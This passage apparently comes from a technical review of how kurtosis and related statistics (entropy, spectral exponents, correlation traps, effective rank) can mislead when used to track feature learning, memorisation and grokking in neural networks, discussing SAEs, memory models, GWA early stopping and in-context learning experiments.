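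In 20 of 21 dictionaries for the Pythia models, the main reorganisation of the unembedding fell between step 512 and about step 1,600. In measurements of the weights that used no dictionary, the largest movement came just before this period. The timing is therefore much better evidence about the model than the share of fading features, which was much less stable.

In the compressor example, the choice of checkpoint used to fit the compressor could determine whether kurtosis rises or falls. Suppose that, between an early and a late checkpoint, the network only reverses the signs of six suitably chosen neurons, which leaves the information in the activations unchanged. A compressor fitted to the late checkpoint isolates one source there but gets an even mixture from the early checkpoint, so the excess kurtosis rises from 1.7 to 27. With a compressor fitted to the early checkpoint, it falls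 from 27 to 1.7.

### Units that never become active

A module's output can also depend on a part of the activations that is the same for every input. Simon and colleagues studied this effect in the layers with large, nearly constant coordinates described earlier. Let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of unit $i$, let $x$ be the network's activations, and let $\mu$ be their mean over inputs. Before the SAE has trained, the unit receives

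$$w_i\cdot x=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term on the right is constant. If it is negative and much larger in magnitude than the second, the unit's input never rises above zero, so the unit is "dead" from the start. Other units die because a few units with large positive constants always fill the limited number of active places.

When an SAE was trained in the ordinary way on a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75 per cent of the SAE's units were dead by the end. Almost none were dead when Simon and colleagues centred the activations by setting the SAE's starting bias to their typical value. If the living units are equally active, the neuron-scale kurtosis of the SAE's output is one divided by the living share, so it would be about 4 without centring and about 1 with it, even though the network and layer are the same.

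This kurtosis could also change during the SAE's own training. Some dead units revive as the bias gradually learns the mean, which took hundreds of thousands of steps or more when the constant coordinates were large. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias in an experiment on artificial activations, the units with permanently negative inputs stayed dead. A gradual fall in kurtosis might therefore mean only that the SAE is learning to subtract a constant.

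The network can also be the original cause. If the mean of its activations grows between checkpoints, new SAEs fitted to later checkpoints would start with more dead units. That change in the network might be only a larger constant rather than a new feature.

### Joint training in a memory model

It is harder to tell what has learned when the network and the module train together. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) studied systems in which an encoder compresses each chunk of text into one vector, called a memory. A decoder predicts further text from these memories and the latest tokens.

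One test was to copy a passage of 512 tokens. A decoder that ignores the memories still gets about 42 per cent of the tokens right, because it can often guess the next token from the preceding ones. The table gives copying accuracy for two training objectives, with the encoder either frozen or trained together with the decoder.

| Training objective | Frozen encoder | Both trained |
|---|---|---|
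| Next-token prediction | 42.6% | 43.7% |
| Next-token prediction and copying | 82.7% | 86.1% |

With the encoder frozen, only the decoder could learn, so the additional 40 points came from training the decoder. The gain was almost the same when both parts trained, but the final scores alone don't show whether the encoder learned to store more, the decoder learned to read the memories better, or both. Badger's other experiments suggest that both parts had to learn, since encoders trained only to predict the next token stored little of the text.

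The added module can also cause a poor result. Badger took encoders whose memories contained nearly all of the text, froze them, and trained new decoders to copy the text. The memories gave no benefit until the decoders had practised reproducing text from memories alone. A flat curve at the decoder would therefore not have meant that the memories lacked the information.

Even a well-trained new decoder may recover less than the original one. An encoder and decoder trained together recovered 91.8 per cent of the tokens in a text, but when Badger froze an encoder of this kind and trained a new decoder, they recovered 77.0 per cent. Badger does not think the new decoder substantially underestimates what the encoder stores, and the gap was smaller on his measure of information, 0.968 against 0.952. But an estimate based on the new decoder's token accuracy would be about 15 points too low.

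Measuring the kurtosis of the memories would not settle the question either. A rise during joint training would mean the encoder's output had changed, but the encoder might only be storing the same amount of information in a different format, with the decoder adjusting to match.

### Measuring before the module and freezing each part

Three controls can narrow down where a change in kurtosis comes from. All of them should use the same inputs throughout.

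| Control | If the rise remains | If the rise disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the activations that enter the module | The network's output changed too | The change may be in the module |
| Freeze the network and train the module | Training the module is enough | The network has to train as well |
| Freeze the module and train the network | Training the network is enough | The module has to train as well |

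Measuring kurtosis before the module would have resolved the original compressor example, since every neuron there has an excess kurtosis of 1.7 throughout. A flat curve before the module does not generally prove that the network stayed the same, so researchers should also compute CKA between checkpoints. If the network and the module trained together, a rise before the module does not show that the network would have changed this way without it.

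Freezing the network shows whether training the module alone can produce the curve, but the module may still depend on what the network had already learned. Repeating the experiment on a random network tests that. If the curve looks the same on the trained and random networks, it is not evidence that the network learned anything. Comparing with shuffled targets, as described earlier for measures of compression, would show whether the curve depends on the task being learnable.

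Freezing the module requires choosing a version, and the sign-reversal example shows that an early and a late version can produce opposite curves. Using random weights avoids favouring either checkpoint, but the module may then be too insensitive to show much. A random unit that reads the 16 neurons has an average excess kurtosis of 4.5 both when every neuron mixes all the sources and when each neuron carries only one source. With 1,000 sources and neurons instead of 16, the average is 0.08 in both cases, which would be hard to distinguish from a Gaussian.

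### Swapping early and late versions

After joint training, researchers can also combine early and late versions of the network and the module. Let $K_{EL}$ be the kurtosis of the module's output when the network is the early version and the module is the late one, and name the other three pairs in the same way. The total change is then

$$K_{LL}-K_{EE}=(K_{LE}-K_{EE})+(K_{EL}-K_{EE})+(K_{LL}-K_{LE}-K_{EL}+K_{EE})$$

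The first bracket is the effect of replacing only the network, and the second is the effect of replacing only the module. The third is the interaction, the part that appears only when both change. He, Shen and colleagues use the same kind of decomposition for a token's logit, which is the dot product of the final activations $h$ and the token's unembedding weights $w$:

$$\Delta(h\cdot w)=\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

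If the interaction is small, the table gives a fairly clear answer. But parts that train together adapt to each other, and then the interaction can account for the whole change. Suppose that, during joint training, the compressor learns to isolate one source while the network reverses the signs of the same six neurons as before. The excess kurtosis of the four pairs is

| | Early compressor | Late compressor |
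|---|---|---|
| Early network | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Late network | 1.7 | 27 |

Replacing only the network or only the compressor has no effect, so the whole rise of 25.3 comes from their interaction. Dividing the rise equally between them would credit the network with half of it, although the network only reversed some signs and the compressor did all the useful learning.

This problem extends beyond signs. A late network could multiply its activations by any invertible matrix, and a late compressor could undo this in its own weights. The output of the late pair would stay the same, but the output of the mixed pairs could change, so it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. He, Shen and colleagues point out an exact case in language models, where the scale of each final coordinate can move between the last normalisation layer and the unembedding. This leaves every logit unchanged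 but changes the result of swapping unembeddings between checkpoints.

One remedy is to align the two versions of the network before swapping them. In the example, reversing the six signs again lets the late compressor isolate its source from the early network, which shows that the learning happened in the compressor. This works because the difference between the two networks is known exactly.

In real models, the result can depend heavily on the alignment. He, Shen and colleagues tested whether Pythia-1B chose verbs that agreed with their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". At step 1,000, its accuracy was 0.800 with its own unembedding and 0.925 with the final one. This gain suggests that the activations already contained information that the early unembedding could not use. But when they rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell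 to 0.566. The rotation may have removed an accidental advantage of the coordinates or damaged something the unembedding had learned.

A different swap gave a more robust result. Applying the step-1,000 unembedding to activations from step 256 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). After alignment, an unembedding from a later checkpoint still worked better than the model's own.

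Some encoders and decoders work poorly together even with further training. Badger compared transformers with "mixers", which combine tokens using fixed learned weights instead of attention. Mixers were generally the better encoders and transformers the better decoders. But when he trained transformer decoders on memories from frozen mixer encoders, they learned less efficiently than decoders given no memories. A mixed pair can therefore score poorly even if both its encoder and its decoder are good.

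Changing how fast one part learns avoids mixed pairs. He, Shen and colleagues trained three models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. The typical feature in the unembedding peaked at step 128 with the slowest rate, 64 with the middle rate and 32 with the fastest, while the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, and changing the rate also changed how the rest of the model trained. The equivalent test for a compressor would repeat the joint training with the compressor learning faster or slower. If kurtosis rose earlier when the compressor learned faster, the timing of the rise would be poor evidence of when the network itself had learned something.

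## Whether shape statistics predict generalisation or memorisation

A change in kurtosis could be useful even if nobody knew its cause, as long as it predicted how the network would perform on new data. A statistic might rank finished models, show when to stop training, or warn that accuracy is about to change. It has to work without labelled test data, since a researcher with that data can measure accuracy directly. Most attempts at such predictions so far have used other statistics, or have computed kurtosis on something other than weights or activations.

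### The kurtosis of outputs

Researchers can also compute kurtosis on a network's outputs and test this measure in a teacher–student experiment, where a known function (the teacher) labels random inputs and a network (the student) learns from the labels. If the inputs are independent Gaussians and the teacher squares the first input, the labels have an excess kurtosis of 12. If the student's outputs start out Gaussian, their excess kurtosis will rise from 0 to 12 as the student learns the rule.

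The student's output kurtosis must be measured on inputs outside the training set, because a student that has memorised every label, even shuffled labels, reproduces their kurtosis on the training inputs. Matching the teacher's kurtosis on new inputs doesn't prove that the student learned the rule either. If the teacher squares the first input, a student that squares the second instead would produce outputs with the same excess kurtosis of 12. And if the teacher adds up its inputs, its outputs are Gaussian, so a student could recover the rule with no change in kurtosis.

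Output kurtosis can also depend on the network's size. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that a very wide network trained on a fixed number of examples behaves approximately like a Gaussian process, so its output for any one input is approximately Gaussian across networks with different random weights. When the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, Ariosto finds a link to Student's t-processes, which have heavier tails. A Student's t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of $6/(\nu-4)$ for $\nu$ above 4, which is 1 at $\nu=10$. This kurtosis is measured across networks rather than across inputs, but it shows that non-Gaussian outputs don't necessarily mean that a network has found a particular rule.

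### A kurtosis correction for early stopping

Accuracy on new data sometimes falls if training goes on too long, so researchers usually hold back some labelled data and stop when accuracy on it peaks. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) proposes replacing the held-out data with a measure that uses only the training data and includes a kurtosis term.

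For each training example, they take the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. The example's score $\gamma$ is the cosine of the angle between this change and the current weights. A positive score means that the example pushes the weights further in the direction they already point, and a negative score means that it pushes against them. They use only the last layer, because including earlier layers made the signal worse. Gradient-Weight Alignment (GWA) then combines the scores of all the examples:

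$$\mathrm{GWA}=\frac{\text{mean of }\gamma}{\text{excess kurtosis of }\gamma+1.2}$$

This is the kurtosis of alignment scores across examples, so it can change while the kurtosis of the weights and activations stays the same. Hölzl and colleagues divide by it because a high value suggests that a few unusual examples have disproportionate influence. The correction can be large. With a mean score of 0.2, GWA is 0.17 if the scores are Gaussian but 0.05 if they follow a Laplace distribution.

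They trained two kinds of image classifier, a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt), and stopped each where GWA was highest after a warm-up period. The table compares their test accuracy, in per cent, with that of models stopped using held-out data.

| Model and training data | 10% held out | 1% held out | GWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.70 |
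| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.25 |

GWA did about as well as the standard method. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs often differed from one another by more than the methods did. The models stopped by GWA also trained on the data that the standard method held back, so some of their advantage over the 10 per cent split may come from having more examples. On ImageNet, the standard method did slightly better than GWA when it held back only 1 per cent of the data.

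The evidence that GWA measures generalisation is stronger in a run that overfitted wrong labels. In that run, GWA had a rank correlation of 0.97 with held-out accuracy and 0.56 with training accuracy. Gradient size correlated more strongly with training accuracy (0.90) than with held-out accuracy (0.24).

It's less clear how much the kurtosis term contributes. Across different models, Hölzl and colleagues found a strong correlation between alignment and test accuracy, but they used only the mean score. They plot the mean and kurtosis separately to support the correction. They acknowledge that the mean can be enough in simple cases, but argue that in noisier ones the kurtosis shows changes that the mean doesn't.

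The formula also fails for some distributions. Excess kurtosis can be as low as −2, but Hölzl and colleagues chose 1.2 because they treat −1.2, the excess kurtosis of a uniform distribution, as a limit that real scores will not reach. If the scores form two equally large bell curves whose centres are separated by 3.7 times the standard deviation of each curve, the denominator is zero. If the centres are further apart, GWA is negative even when the mean is positive. Hölzl and colleagues report that the scores sometimes split into two groups, usually late in training, and list this as a failure case.

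Completely random labels provide the best test of whether GWA can detect memorisation, because there is no rule to learn. At first the mean score was near zero and the kurtosis was high. As the network memorised the labels, the mean rose rapidly, the kurtosis fell, and GWA rose sharply before declining. A researcher who stopped training at the peak would have chosen a model that performed at chance on new images. Hölzl and colleagues consider this sharp rise and decay a distinctive sign of memorisation, but recognising it requires the whole curve, and the early part looks like successful learning.

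Models that had already been trained on other data needed a different stopping rule, because their GWA started high and dipped before rising. Under the new rule, the search for the peak begins only after the dip.

### Entropy of activations

Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, had earlier tried to detect memorisation from activations, using entropy instead of kurtosis. They sorted each neuron's activations across many inputs into bins and calculated

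$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of inputs in bin $j$. Entropy is zero if all the activations fall in one bin and highest if they are spread evenly over the bins. Bansal and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between pairs of neurons, which is high when one neuron's activation reveals a lot about the other's.

They distinguished two kinds of memorisation. In the first, a network learns a shortcut, such as telling digits apart by a colour that happened to match the label during training. In the second, it stores individual examples. Compared with networks that generalised, those that relied on shortcuts had lower entropy and higher mutual information, while those trained on shuffled labels had higher entropy and lower mutual information.

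Both kinds of memorisation reduce accuracy on new data, but they move entropy in opposite directions. A researcher therefore can't interpret a single entropy value without knowing which kind to expect or having a model known to generalise to compare it with. Bansal and colleagues state this limitation and add that values from networks of different sizes are not comparable.

When the researchers knew which kind of memorisation to expect, the statistics ranked models well on tasks with artificial shortcuts or shuffled labels. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.6 and 1. With five models, a $\tau$ of 0.6 would mean that two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. On a dataset of biographies in which gender was a naturally occurring shortcut for predicting a person's occupation, $\tau$ was only between 0.07 and 0.6, depending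 on the statistic and the measure of bias.

These results do not carry over to kurtosis, because the two statistics need not move together.

| Activations of one neuron | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Silent except on one input in 100 | 0.08 bits | 98 |
| Two values, equally common | 1 bit | 1 |
| 16 evenly spaced values, equally common | 4 bits | 1.8 |

Entropy increases down the table, while kurtosis falls and then rises slightly. Entropy also does not depend on how far apart the bins are. If the neuron in the first row became ten times as active on its one input, neither statistic would change. But if one input in 1,000 moved to a much higher bin, kurtosis would rise steeply and entropy would barely change.

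Bansal and colleagues compared trained models and suggested tracking the same statistics during training as future work. More recent studies have applied other measures to individual networks over long training runs, where a network can start to generalise and later stop, so a statistic has to detect both changes.

### A collapse after grokking

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network without weight decay on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for 10 million steps. The network fitted its training set within about 100,000 steps, and its test accuracy peaked at around 1 million. Test accuracy then fell to about 50 per cent while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse "anti-grokking". In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), they also found a late collapse in a small transformer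 trained on modular addition.

The digit-network study compared several measures that other researchers had proposed for tracking grokking. One was activation sparsity, the share of activations below a threshold. It rose as the network learned to generalise, levelled off briefly around peak accuracy, and then kept rising as accuracy collapsed. It also levelled off in a second run with weight decay, where accuracy fell only slightly, so the levelling off did not show whether a collapse would follow.

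Another measure, absolute weight entropy, is calculated from the weights themselves:

$$H_{\mathrm{abs}}=-\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|\log|w_{ij}|$$

Earlier work had suggested that a sharp fall in this quantity signals generalisation. In the 2025 study, it also fell sharply during the collapse, so a researcher following that rule would have mistaken the collapse for generalisation.

Part of the problem may be that this quantity depends on the overall size of the weights. The terms $|w_{ij}|$ don't sum to 1 as probabilities would, so it isn't an entropy in the usual sense. For example, 1,000 weights of size 0.5 give a total of 347, but if they all double to 1, the total is 0. The weights kept growing overall in the run without weight decay, so the fall may reflect that growth rather than a change in the distribution's shape. Kurtosis would not have this problem, because it stays the same when all the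 weights are scaled equally.

Prakash and Martin did not include kurtosis in their comparison, so their results don't show whether it would have detected the collapse. The measures they favour come from the spectrum of each weight matrix.

### The spectral exponent

For a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N\ge M$, they compute the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of

$$X=\frac{1}{N}W^{\top}W$$

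These are the squared singular values of $W$, divided by $N$. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix lie between

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

In trained networks, some eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. Prakash and Martin fit a power law to this upper tail, in which the density of eigenvalues $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, because the density falls more slowly as $\lambda$ increases. According to a theory that Martin helped to develop, layers generalise best when $\alpha$ is 2, and a lower value indicates overfitting.

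| Layer of the digit network | $\alpha$ before grokking | $\alpha$ at peak test accuracy | $\alpha$ after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The exponent kept falling, so its direction did not distinguish grokking from the collapse any better than the direction of activation sparsity did. Its advantage is that the theory sets a threshold of 2 in advance, but the average at peak accuracy was 2.9. In the 2026 paper's modular addition example, $\alpha$ was about 2 when the transformer generalised and then rose to 3.1 in the collapse. A value above 2 can therefore occur before generalisation, during it or after it has been lost.

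The two papers also differ on whether the exponent $\alpha$ gives advance warning. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that $\alpha$ fell below 2 just before and during the drop in accuracy. In 2026, they wrote that it fell below 2 just after a significant drop, although they still describe it as an early warning.

Kurtosis cannot replace $\alpha$, because rotating the coordinates can greatly change a matrix's kurtosis but does not change its singular values, which determine $\alpha$.

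### What produces a correlation trap

Prakash and Martin's second measure is more closely related to kurtosis. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, recompute the eigenvalues, and count any eigenvalue far above the upper limit for a random matrix as a "correlation trap". Shuffling preserves only the distribution of the entries, so traps must come from that distribution, which also determines weight kurtosis.

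Prakash and Martin associate traps with a large shift in the mean weight. Very large individual entries are another possible cause. Standard results on random matrices make it possible to compare the two. Suppose the entries have standard deviation 1, apart from the change in question. Giving every entry a mean of $m$ adds a matrix with a single non-zero singular value, and so does adding one entry of size $a$. In the first case, let $\theta^2=m^2M$, and in the second, let $\theta^2=a^2/N$. An eigenvalue separates from the rest once $\theta^2$ exceeds $\sqrt{M/N}$, and it then lies near

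$$\frac{(1+\theta^2)(M/N+\theta^2)}{\theta^2}$$

A trap therefore appears when

$$|m|>(NM)^{-1/4}\qquad\text{or}\qquad |a|>(NM)^{1/4}$$

For a $200\times200$ matrix, the size of the network's second layer, a mean of only 0.07 standard deviations or a single entry of about 14 standard deviations is enough to produce a trap. Shifting the mean doesn't change kurtosis, but an entry of $a$ standard deviations in an $N\times M$ matrix adds about $a^4/(NM)$, which is more than 1 whenever the entry is large enough to produce a trap.

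| Entries of a $200\times200$ matrix | Largest eigenvalue after shuffling | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | about 4 | 3 |
| Gaussian with mean 0.5 | 52 | 3 |
| Gaussian with one entry of 30 | 6.7 | 22 |
| Laplace | about 4 | 6 |

A trap and raised kurtosis can each occur without the other. The second row has a trap with no change in kurtosis, and the last has twice the Gaussian kurtosis with no trap. The largest value in a Laplace sample of this size is typically about 7 or 8, too small to separate an eigenvalue.

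The number of traps helps to tell the two causes apart, because a shifted mean can produce only one trap, however large the shift. After the collapse, the second layer had one trap, which a shifted mean could explain. The first layer had 7.5 on average, so most of those must have another cause. Very large entries are the likely explanation, since shuffling removes any pattern in the arrangement of the weights. If so, the kurtosis of the first layer should have risen by at least about 6 during the collapse, because each remaining trap requires roughly one entry that adds 1 or more to the kurtosis. Kurtosis might then have detected the collapse in the first layer but not in the second.

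Researchers could check this on saved copies of the network by subtracting the mean weight from every entry, which would remove any traps that came from the mean, and counting the traps again. They could then cap the largest entries and see whether the remaining traps disappeared.

Traps do not reliably predict how far accuracy will fall. In the run with weight decay, the first layer ended with two traps and the second with one, although accuracy dropped only slightly. The second layer also had one trap in the run where accuracy collapsed. It's also uncertain when the traps first appeared. One table in the 2025 paper lists a trap in each of the two layers at peak accuracy, but the paper's text, another of its tables and the 2026 paper all report none.

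Prakash and Martin offer more direct evidence that the digit network was memorising. During the collapse, the leading singular vector of the first layer came to resemble a handwritten 8. Shuffling the matrix would scramble this pattern, so it can't produce a trap in the shuffled matrix.

### When to take the reading

A statistic can also mislead when researchers measure it at the wrong time. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) examined the practice of measuring a network at the step where it groks and treating the result as a property of the finished solution. The statistic was the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector.

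Truong trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 59 and defined grokking as the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90 per cent. In the fastest networks on modular addition, effective rank was about 50 at that step and fell to about 7 by the end of training. Most of that fall took a further 18,000 steps, about as many as the networks had needed to grok. Across the networks that fully generalised, effective rank at grokking was usually three to five times its final value. In transformers it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

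An early measurement can also miss differences between networks. Truong fixed the overall size of the weights at a different level in each set of runs. At two neighbouring levels, the embedding's effective ranks were 46 and 48 at grokking, but 42 and 12 after long training. The rank fell little in the first set because those runs never fully generalised.

The length of the delay depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, 87 per cent of the fall in effective rank had happened by the time of grokking. Adding only layer normalisation reduced this to 25 per cent. The same reading at the same accuracy can therefore occur when the process is nearly finished in one network but still at an early stage in another.

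Truong measured the participation ratio, a close relative of kurtosis, but not kurtosis itself. The participation ratio is usually defined as one divided by the IPR of the singular values, and it was 2.2 times too high at grokking in the networks where Truong compared several measures. Fourth-power statistics can therefore have the same problem, at least when computed on singular values. On modular addition, the IPR of neurons in the Fourier basis also keeps rising after accuracy has peaked.

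Training for longer doesn't always solve this. In some of Truong's networks, effective rank settled at about 22 after grokking, then fell again to about 4 as the overall size of the weights roughly doubled. In Prakash and Martin's digit network, a reading taken at the end of training would come from a network that no longer generalised well. Reporting the statistic throughout training, alongside test accuracy, avoids having to decide which step counts as the end.

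Some measures change before accuracy does. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of how well a network's Fourier components are synchronised reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. This measure can forecast grokking, but using it depends on knowing that the task can be solved with waves.

Small samples can make a statistic look predictive when it isn't. In an early version of the analysis, with four or five weight levels per task, the rank correlation between weight level and time of compression was 0.95 on modular addition, but it fell to 0.29 with nine levels. Kurtosis curves from a few training runs could easily show a similar false pattern.

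### Changing the kurtosis of the training tasks

All the results above are correlations between a statistic and a network's behaviour. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, delayed memorisation by deliberately changing the kurtosis of the training tasks, rather than of the weights or activations.

In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. In their experiment, each task is a list of eight numbers, $\beta$. The network sees 16 examples of inputs $x$ with outputs

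$$y=\beta^{\top}x+\text{noise}$$

and has to predict the output for another input. The training data use only 256 different tasks. A network can generalise by estimating $\beta$ from the examples, which works for any task. Or it can memorise the 256 tasks and work out which of them best fits the examples, which gives lower error in training but fails on new tasks.

Turnbull and Simon first analysed kernel regression, a simpler method that does not learn its own features. They found that it learns the memorising solution in stages, starting with the simplest statistics of the training tasks. The mean and covariance are enough for an approximate version of the generalising solution. Later stages use skewness, the fourth cumulant and higher-order statistics, which move the predictions closer to the specific training tasks. For a Gaussian distribution, these later statistics are all zero, so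 those stages contribute nothing.

If the tasks have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, their fourth cumulant in a given direction is their excess kurtosis in that direction. The excess kurtosis of 256 tasks drawn from a Gaussian will differ from zero by chance, with a standard error of about 0.31. These deviations help to distinguish the 256 tasks from other Gaussian draws, so a network can use them to memorise the tasks.

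To test this, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers with Adam on three pools of 256 tasks. The first pool consisted of ordinary Gaussian draws, adjusted to have mean 0 and equal variance in every direction. In the second, they reduced the fourth cumulant to 0.3 times its original value, and in the third they set it to zero. All the transformers first approached the generalising solution. The one trained on the first pool began to memorise earliest, and the one trained on the second began later. The one trained on the third kept generalising until training ended.

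The modified pools may differ from the ordinary pool in a second way. According to the description of the results, both modified pools were symmetric, with each task matched by one of the opposite sign. This removes skewness, which, under the theory, a network would otherwise use before the fourth cumulant. The difference between the two modified pools is therefore better evidence that the fourth cumulant itself matters.

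The result also doesn't mean that heavy tails cause memorisation. By chance, the ordinary pool's kurtosis would be slightly above 3 in some directions and slightly below 3 in others, so setting the fourth cumulant to zero lowers kurtosis in the former and raises it in the latter.

A model can generalise without a nearly Gaussian pool of training tasks. In another experiment, Turnbull and Simon trained a simpler model on only four tasks of three numbers each, chosen to have mean 0 and equal variance in every direction. It generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised the tasks after a billion training samples. Four such tasks form a regular tetrahedron, so their kurtosis lies between 1 and 2.33 in every direction, well below the Gaussian value of 3. The shape of the pool determines what there is to memorise, but how soon a model memorises it also depends on how quickly the model can learn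 complicated functions.

Turnbull and Simon fixed the kurtosis of the tasks before training, but the weights or activations could have had any kurtosis in each of the three runs. Their intervention therefore does not validate kurtosis as a measurement inside a network. Activation kurtosis depends heavily on the optimiser, so two transformers with the same pool of tasks to memorise could differ greatly in activation kurtosis if one were trained with Adam and the other with OrthoAdam.

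Training on all three pools with both optimisers would separate the effects of the two kinds of kurtosis. If the start of memorisation depended on the pool but not on the optimiser, activation kurtosis could vary without affecting it. If memorisation also began at a different time under OrthoAdam, activation kurtosis might affect the timing, although the optimiser could have changed it in some other way. To show that internal kurtosis forecasts memorisation, researchers would also have to find a change in it that came before the error on new tasks began to rise and did not appear in the transformer that kept generalising.
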